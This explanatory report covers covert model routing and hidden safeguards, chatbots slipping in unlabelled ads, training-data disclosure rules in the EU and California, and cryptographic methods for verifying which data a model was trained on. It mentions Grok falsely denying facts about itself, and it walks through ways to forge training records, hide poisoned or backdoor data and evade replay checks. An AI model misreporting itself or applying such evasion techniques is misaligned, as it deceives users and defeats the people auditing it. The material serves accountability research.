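In September 2025, paying subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was also switching models when conversations became emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the router works message by message, may send sensitive topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and returns to the chosen model afterwards (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that users had also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Earlier that month, OpenAI had described a router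 for moments of "acute distress", a narrower category than sensitive or emotional topics. OpenAI gave no figure for how many messages the router moved.

Providers have good reasons to route someone in distress to a more careful model, but subscribers objected mainly to the secrecy and lack of choice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users couldn't turn the router off and had no clear sign of when it switched models. Turley answered that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Few people would think to ask in the middle of an emotional conversation, and Grok's false denial in May 2025 shows the risk of relying on a chatbot's account of itself.

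OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity in February 2026, rerouting some requests for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI promised notices of rerouting in all its Codex programs within days, but at that point only a test version had them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer described Codex becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The customer suggested the security measure as a possible cause, without confirmation from OpenAI.

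In August 2026, a user wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded and routed to the 5.5* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that technical data attached to some answers named GPT-5.5 mini while the visible label still read GPT-5.6. If the user is right, the label was false, which is worse than having no label. OpenAI's staff replied that account activity can temporarily limit a paying customer's access to models, that they couldn't give details of the checks, and that they had improved the behaviour. They did not address the label. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious logins and possible violations of its terms among the reasons for such limits, and says users "may" receive a notification.

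Substitution can also give people a stronger model than the one they chose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to selected users of programming tools. Customers may have received better answers, but their data, including working passwords, went to a company they hadn't chosen. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this dispute, but it could see the incoming traffic, which the customers could not. Moonshot had already denied a different charge in July, that it trained its models on Claude's answers, according to Hamamoto's *Anthropic Names Seven Chinese Labs for "Illicit Distillation"* (2026).

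### The safeguard that users weren't meant to see

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against people using it to build competing frontier models. This safeguard was designed to be invisible, unlike the other new ones, which visibly switched to a weaker model. According to the original description, preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguard would make Claude less effective through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights.

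Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, it would have affected around 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share.

Researchers objected at once, and the company reversed course the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*, quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff." The article describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. But under the text that Willison preserved, which explicitly rules out such a switch, Fable itself would have given worse answers.

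According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the Claude apps now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. A business using the API gets a refusal with a reason or, if it has enabled a fallback, a response that records the change of model.

The case for hiding a safeguard is that a determined rule-breaker who sees a refusal will know to reword the request or go elsewhere. Anthropic also wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers with weaker safeguards, and it cited America's lead in advanced chips. But classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. If the hidden version wrongly flagged a researcher, they would have received bad help without knowing there was anything to appeal. The public found out only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a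 paragraph of its safety document. Without that disclosure, affected users would have had only a vague sense that Fable was bad at their work.

### Would people notice advertising?

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot at the University of Michigan that advertised products in its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). The software sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics and inferred a profile of the user from their messages. It then picked a product at random from ten candidates for that topic and instructed the model to mention it.

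The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and kept 179 in the analysis. Participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups of about 30. Each group used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, and got answers without ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a "Sponsored" button. Everyone did three set tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then did a task of their own, and then chatted freely for three minutes.

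In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. Even with the label, 49% noticed no ads, and almost nobody clicked the button for more information. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without ads, apparently because some mistook the product mentions for references. The label lowered their trust. Standard tests wouldn't have revealed the ads either, because accuracy fell by only about 2% on some of them.

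The evidence that ads changed people's choices is weaker. Twenty-seven participants asked the chatbot about an advertised product, and the group that saw unlabelled ads from GPT-4o felt more positive about products than the others did. Twenty-one people planned to act on the chatbot's suggestions, but that count includes people who saw no ads, and the examples are a meal plan and tips for baking bread. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions. Users of any useful chatbot could easily feel the same, and the experiment didn't measure purchases.

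It also put an ad into every answer where one was even remotely relevant, averaging almost eight per conversation. A company that inserted ads less often would annoy people less and be harder to catch.

### What version pinning and changelogs cover

A business can protect itself from some of these changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, instead of a name like `chat-latest`, which can point to a different version over time. Anthropic's model IDs all refer to fixed versions, but Anthropic promises only that the weights will stay the same.

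Pinning would have helped in some of the cases above. The 2026 changes to Claude Code didn't touch the API, so a business that sent its own requests there kept its settings. The faults of August 2025 did reach API customers, even though their model IDs pointed to the right weights throughout. The choice of host mattered more, since at its peak the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but only 0.18% of those on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

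An intermediary that offers a provider's model can also change how requests are handled. When requests for GPT-5.3 Codex began failing on 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026), which offers the model to programmers, told users that it was automatically rerouting traffic. Its update at 17:21 UTC didn't specify whether the requests were going to another model or to another host of the same one. Either may be better than an error message for someone in the middle of a job, but if the requests went to another model, users were no longer getting the one they chose.

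What appears in a changelog depends on what the company counts as a change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to list known limitations. Five months later, subscribers were again asking what had happened, this time because of a new router, which arguably isn't an update to a model. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic opened an account on X to explain product decisions and promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Neither company promised to publish its routine server changes. Even if Anthropic had listed the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, customers would probably have overlooked it, as Anthropic's own engineers initially did.

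A deprecation notice gives the date a provider will withdraw a model, so that customers can test a replacement. That date limits how long customers can pin the model, but the notice doesn't cover how the provider runs it until then. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether the service delivers the model the customer contracted for.

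## What must developers disclose about training data, and what do they disclose?

Developers who offer a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must publish a summary of its training data, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Most large developers now publish some information, but usually not enough for an author or a newspaper to find out whether their work was used to train a model.

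Some developers used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future, a European digital policy group, reports in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4. The group blames growing competition.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act has required providers to publish a summary of their models' training content since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The requirement also covers open-weight models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the requirement took effect. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15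 million, whichever is higher.

A summary must cover all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover text that a model retrieves while running, so most injected context falls outside the rule.

Providers report the amount of training data in three very wide bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion weights all fall in the top band.

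Providers must name a free public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. If a provider used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5%, so the provider would only have to describe them generally.

For websites that the provider crawled itself, the form requires it to list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A provider that crawled a million sites would list 100,000 names, and a small blog would probably not be among them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer site owners who ask about unlisted domains. Small companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

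Many of the gaps exist to protect trade secrets. Providers only have to disclose whether they have licensed data and of what kind, on the theory that rightsholders already know about their own deals. They must name private datasets from other sources only if those are already publicly known. They don't have to list individual works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for weakening the group's proposal, which would have required precise figures. Keeping the proportions secret seems easier to defend than the 3% rule, since a novelist mainly needs to know whether a book is in the data.

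### Who has published summaries

The biggest developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future found in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models came out in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

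They graded the five using 242 questions, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, and gave more weight to the important ones. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled its document as the official summary. In answer to the form's question about crawled data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

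More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It couldn't find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

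The large developers mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness, while small European projects such as Pleias and Apertus get As. The researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a developer can get a C without having broken the law. The form also favours some business models. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed data, scores well partly because it has little to disclose.

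The lab complained that the summaries are hard to find, noting that OpenAI links to its own from a general help page. It also complained that, as of August, no provider had named the websites it crawled.

### GPT-6 Astra, field by field

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

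| Field | What the form requires | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A band for each kind of data | The top band for text, images, audio and video |
| Latest data | Month and year | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" |
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, with links | Common Crawl, with no link or date |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the kinds | "Other", and all four kinds |
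| Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawler | Name, purpose, behaviour and dates | GPTBot, which is designed to obey websites' opt-outs; about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domain names | Categories, such as legal and government resources |
| User data | Whether it came from chats with this model or from other products | No to the first, yes to the second |
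| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
| Other sources | A description | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, including work by experienced professionals |
| Illegal content | Measures taken | Measures that "may include" filters and keyword rules |

OpenAI's first answer about user data is "no", presumably because nobody could have chatted with GPT-6 Astra before it existed. Under the "yes" answer, OpenAI explains that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. Someone who reads only the "no" could mistakenly take it to mean that OpenAI didn't train the model on people's chats.

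OpenAI's answer on licensing is also odd, because the official form has no "Other" box. OpenAI says its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to private archives, or both, so a publisher's readers still can't tell whether the publisher sold its archive for training.

OpenAI's disclosure gives March 2013 as a collection date, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it can't have crawled anything in 2013. The date field may include pages that someone else collected earlier, but OpenAI doesn't explain. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, comes out in dated versions, and nobody can look up the pages without knowing which versions OpenAI used.

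The missing domain names matter most to people who want to enforce their rights. The publisher Like Company is suing Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that the articles had trained Gemini, which made the questions about training hypothetical. The judges don't have to follow this advice. A list of crawled domains is the kind of evidence such a publisher needs.

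OpenAI can also change a summary after publishing it. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assesses a text last updated on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and labelled "v1", which does not indicate that an earlier text existed. The Commission's form has a space for links to previous versions. A published hash of each version would let anyone who had kept a copy prove what the summary previously contained.

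The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

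California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that the public in California can use, and requires developers to post a high-level summary of the training data on their websites. They must describe the data's sources, its amount and how they cleaned it. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed datasets, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

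The law sets no standard form for disclosures and assigns no agency to enforce it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect it to be enforced through California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself. An author whose book is in the data would struggle to show that, since the harm comes from the training.

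xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its models.

On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He found that xAI had the right to sue, because California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional (law firm Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*).

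xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group. The appeal was still pending in late July, when outside groups filed their own briefs.

xAI has published an EU summary of the training data for Grok 4.5. The summary may describe the data usefully without revealing too much to competitors, or it may be too vague to be useful. Its two grades, both C, are consistent with either possibility.

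The United States has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress first introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in 2023. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set national standards for what developers disclose, including information about training data, but Congress hasn't passed it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure companies' overall openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). This third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond.

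Twenty of the indicators concern data. A company gets a point, for example, for naming its top five sources of each type of data, such as licensed data or data written by hired workers. Other indicators cover the size of the data, the languages in it, and whether outsiders can access it.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did particularly badly on training data. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell how much a good test score reflects answers the model had already seen.

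The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators, made several stricter, and added companies that scored badly. But some of the decline was probably real. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven dropped, including Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29.

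Publishing weights didn't guarantee a good score. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, though both let people download their models. The AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models as missing EU summaries, despite IBM's openness. Either IBM hasn't filled in the form or the researchers couldn't find it.

### OLMo 3, a model with searchable data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 along with its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Pretraining used about six trillion tokens. A novelist can search this data for a sentence from their book instead of guessing from a summary whether it was included.

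Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between these extremes. One is a service that lets people check whether a particular document is in the data. That would be enough for the novelist, and the developer could keep the rest of the data private. No current law requires developers to offer such a service.

Ai2 also offers a tool called OLMoTrace, which highlights phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and links to the documents. To make the search fast, Ai2 sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, like a dictionary. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes at most 43 steps for six trillion tokens.

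The tool first finds the longest matching phrases in the answer. Many will be trivial, such as "on the other hand", so it estimates how unusual each one is:

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{N}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the phrase, $c_i$ is how often token $i$ occurs in the training data, and $N$ is the total number of tokens in that data. For a four-token phrase, $P$ is $10^{-8}$ if each token makes up a hundredth of the data, and $10^{-20}$ if each makes up a hundred-thousandth, which makes the phrase much more interesting. OLMoTrace keeps the phrases with the lowest $P$, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 400-token answer yields up to 20 phrases. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole conversation.

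A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. "Paris is the capital of France" appears on so many pages that the model would almost certainly still produce it if one were missing. To test whether a document mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to do for every document.

Even a long, rare match isn't conclusive. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data, apparently by piecing them together from fragments. The reverse problem is probably more common. OLMoTrace looks only for exact wording, so it won't find a document that influenced an answer through a paraphrase or a translation.

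### Why developers withhold

Copyright is probably the strongest reason developers keep their training data secret. Developers who list what they used give potential plaintiffs evidence, and Anthropic settled one lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion. California's penalty of $2,500 per violation is small by comparison, and Shen and colleagues think a developer could rationally choose to break the disclosure law. The risk of lawsuits hardly justifies the secrecy, since one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

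The competition argument is better. Companies spend a lot of money finding and cleaning data, and a rival that knew the sources, filters and mixing proportions could skip much of that work. But a list of websites would reveal far less, because it leaves out the filters and proportions. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose lawyers may well ask where the data came from. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its July brief against xAI's appeal (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) that users need this information to make informed decisions, and that the companies currently control access to it.

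Training data can contain medical details, addresses and private conversations, and publishing all of it would expose them again. That is a good reason not to release the full dataset, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of a news site.

Security is another objection to disclosure, because an attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls could plant text there to influence the next model. The risk is real for obscure sources, but disclosing the largest ones adds little risk, since any attacker would already guess that Wikipedia is in the data.

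### What a summary can't establish

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 sources but lists only 90 of them. A verifier who compares how the model handles listed and unlisted text might confirm all 90 without discovering that ten are missing. To find one of the ten, the verifier would have to guess what it was and test for it.

Shen and colleagues call these two properties precision (whether the developer used what it listed) and recall (whether it listed everything it used). Recall is much harder to check, and it is usually what an author or a privacy regulator cares about. Catch-all entries make it even harder to check. For example, OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra's other public datasets include "scientific and technical content". Almost any scientific dataset could be among them, so nobody can show that one is missing.

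Regulators have struggled even with food labels, which are much easier to check because an inspector can buy the product and send it to a laboratory. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. An inspector can't break a finished model down into its training documents. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but under the AI Act it doesn't go through the data work by work, so regulators must still mostly take the developer's word that the list is complete.

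## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

A developer who keeps the right records during training can give a verifier fairly strong evidence of which data a small language model was trained on. No developer has published such evidence for a frontier model, and the less demanding methods have gaps that a determined cheat could exploit. A working method would let a verifier check a developer's list of training data instead of taking the company's word that it is complete.

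### Why not repeat the training?

The obvious check is to train the model again on the listed data and compare the weights. Training proceeds in steps. In each one the model processes a batch of text, and the software adjusts every weight so that the model would have predicted that batch slightly better:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \nabla L_{i-1}$$

Here $W_i$ denotes the weights after step $i$, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicted the batch. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. In principle, the same starting weights, data, order and settings should always produce the same model.

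*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

The other is that an honest developer would fail the check. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. At 32-bit precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The chips that train models split each sum among many parallel threads that don't always finish in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes carry over into every later step.

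Software can force a fixed order, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. Fixing the order is harder for larger models. With one common way of splitting a model across chips, the available fixed-order settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

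### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the training run, mainly to settle ownership disputes in which two parties claim the same model but only one of them trained it.

The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every $k$ steps, and logs the settings, which data went into each step, and a hash of that data. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the developer's next checkpoint:

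$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for rounding noise. To save work, the verifier repeats only the few largest weight updates in each pass through the data, since a forger who takes shortcuts will probably need some large updates. Storing the checkpoints is also a burden, because a single checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

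Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the finished weights would have to run the training backwards, which takes at least as much computation as running it forwards. Other researchers soon found that the thief could avoid this by inventing a series of checkpoints on a straight line to the stolen weights, with gaps smaller than the tolerance. The thief then alters the data so that each replay barely changes the weights.

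In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this forgery needed very loose settings, which the verifier chooses. It worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% margin, but not with 10 steps and a 1% margin. They also found forgeries that took less computation and were harder to rule out. The verifier always inspects the largest changes between checkpoints, so a forger can include a few genuine large changes and fake the rest.

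Comparing the direction of each change as well as its size stopped every attack known at the time. But Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

Even a secure version of proof-of-learning wouldn't prove which data a developer used, because it only has to stop forgeries that cost less than honest training. A company hiding that it trained on pirated books might be willing to pay for a second training run without them as cover.

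### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder target, called proof of training data. The developer hands over a full training transcript, including the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier should be able to detect a false account of the data even if the developer puts large resources into faking it.

The first task is to stop the developer from inventing an innocent history that ends in the same weights. For example, a developer could claim that the random starting weights happened to be very close to the final ones, or design fake documents that push the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues block both tricks with a committed random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in training:

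$$s = H(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins values end to end, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one comma in one document changes both completely. A developer can't tailor a document to the weights at some point in training, because they have to choose all the documents before they know those weights.

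The verifier then has to check that the checkpoints really came from that data in that order. Choi and colleagues found a cheap way to do this, because language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just processed. They score how well a checkpoint $W$ has memorised a document $d$:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

Suppose the documents the developer kept out of training have an average loss of 3.20. One training document has a loss of 3.19 just before the model trains on it and 3.12 just after, so its score (the held-out average minus its own loss) jumps from 0.01 to 0.08, then fades over the following checkpoints. If the claimed order is false, only about half of the sampled documents will jump by more than the median at the expected point. The chance of at least 65 out of 100 doing so under a false order is about 0.2%.

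They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on public Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The tests calculate the loss about four times for each document in a 1% sample, and each loss calculation takes roughly a third as much compute as a training calculation. The total is therefore 4 × 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any replays.

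The method caught several kinds of cheating. If a developer joins two runs together to hide the beginning of the second, the weights jump suddenly and the model shows no memory of the data before the join. Breaking the jump into small artificial steps doesn't avoid detection, because the fake checkpoints haven't memorised their supposed data. The tests could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

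Undeclared additions are much harder to find, because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a document without knowing which document to test. Choi and colleagues added 5% more data, all computer code, to one segment of the GPT-2 run. The memorisation test didn't detect the addition, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount and a replay exposed the difference.

But that segment held about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million tokens, or nearly 200 novels. A single novel would be far easier to hide. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The verifier must also see the developer's data, weights and code, and have suitable hardware for the replays.

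### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tackle undeclared additions by recording every step as it happens. Their system, which they presented in September 2026, runs a recording program alongside the training software and produces a certificate that a verifier can check later. For each step, the recorder does the following:

1. It summarises the current weights and the optimizer state (mostly running averages of recent gradients), and hashes the batch of data.
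2. After the training software updates the model, it summarises the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far. With a probability of 1%, it repeats the step using the declared training program and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

The trainer has to commit to a result before finding out whether the recorder will replay the step. If the step is chosen for replay, starting a new run doesn't help the trainer, because the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned one as a failure. The recorder also measures the size of the training program, since a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data inside it.

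The replays run on the trainer's own machines, unlike in the earlier schemes. The verifier reads the certificate and checks the starting and final weights, which takes far less work and doesn't require access to the raw data.

The certificate can also be used to answer questions about particular texts, because the recorder hashes every run of $L$ consecutive tokens in a batch. A toy version with $L = 3$ turns the tokens 4, 7, 2, 9 into 472 and 729, then keeps the remainders after dividing by 97, which are 84 and 50. The recorder can compute each number from the previous one by dropping the first digit, multiplying by ten and adding the new token: (472 − 400) × 10 + 9 = 729. Hashing the run at every starting point therefore takes little compute.

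The novelist from the previous section could hash passages from their book and look for matches. A match is evidence that the passage was in the training data, and if the record is complete, finding no match is evidence that it wasn't. The signatures, summaries and replays are meant to ensure that the record is complete. Like OLMoTrace, this search misses paraphrases and translations. When developers release only a model's weights, Liu and Sharma offer protection against undeclared data, but not against a false claim that the developer withheld a particular text.

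The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At 2 billion, it made training at most 19% longer and increased memory use by at most 11%. Replaying 1% of the training steps caught almost all undeclared insertions, swaps and deletions large enough to matter for poisoning a model.

All this depends on the recorder working accurately while it runs on a computer that the trainer controls. The formal proofs assume a cryptographic link between the recorder and that computer. The faster, practical version relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the recorder's core, called the attestor, so that nobody can understand it or extract its secret keys. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't forge the attestor's behaviour, copy its code for other uses, or alter it without invalidating the certificate.

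To test this, they gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to produce a convincing false certificate. The model hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't present the test as a full security audit, and a company with a lot to hide could spend months on the same problem. If the company extracted the keys, it could sign a certificate for any training history it chose.

### What random replay misses

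Suppose a trainer forges 300 steps by training on undeclared text and recording something else. If the recorder replays each step independently with a probability of 0.01, and a replay always exposes a forgery, the chance that all 300 escape is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

That is about a 5% chance of escaping detection, which should worry most cheats. The chance rises to about 50% with 69 forged steps and 99% with only one. Replaying more steps would take a lot of compute, because catching a single forged step 95% of the time would mean replaying 95% of the run.

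A single training step can also include a lot of text. Each batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 491,520 tokens, about the length of three or four novels, and a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over training in their main experiments, so their high detection rates don't apply to a developer who concentrates it in one step.

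The summaries of the weights are meant to narrow this gap. The recorder multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the few numbers that result, called projections. For example, with the single direction (1, 2, 3), the row (5, 1, 2) gives 5 + 2 + 6 = 13. Changing any one weight changes the total, so a cheat has to change at least two to keep it at 13, for instance to (7, 0, 2). With 20 directions, a cheat has to change at least 21 weights in a row to leave its projections the same.

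The recorder takes these projections at every step, including the 99% that it doesn't replay. The summary at the end of one step must match the summary at the start of the next, so a trainer can't easily slip in extra training between recorded steps. After the run, the verifier calculates the same projections from the released weights and looks for them in the certificate. This makes it hard to publish a different model from the one in the record.

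So the projections force a cheating developer to forge the recorded steps themselves, but they don't make the verifier any more likely to replay those steps. Liu and Sharma's proof guarantees at best a 1% chance of catching a single forgery, even one that replaces every weight in the model. A change that large would stand out on the plots of weight changes that Choi and colleagues use, so combining the two methods might help. But the developer would have to save and show checkpoints from around the forged step.

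The guarantee is weaker still against someone who edits the weights directly, in ways the projections don't detect, and leaves the optimizer state alone. Even if the recorder replays that step, it compares only one randomly chosen weight exactly. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this weakness on a model with 100 million weights. They couldn't change its behaviour much on a set of malicious texts without also badly disturbing its predictions on normal ones. This is reassuring, but they tested only one small model, and a cleverer attack might do better.

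### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step, so a single forged step no longer has a 99% chance of going undetected. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training a deep neural network. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), swapping one example, skipping an update or changing a setting makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability. The verifier doesn't see the examples or the gradients, and doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's machine. The training procedure is less private because these proofs generally encode it in public form, as Balan and colleagues point out.

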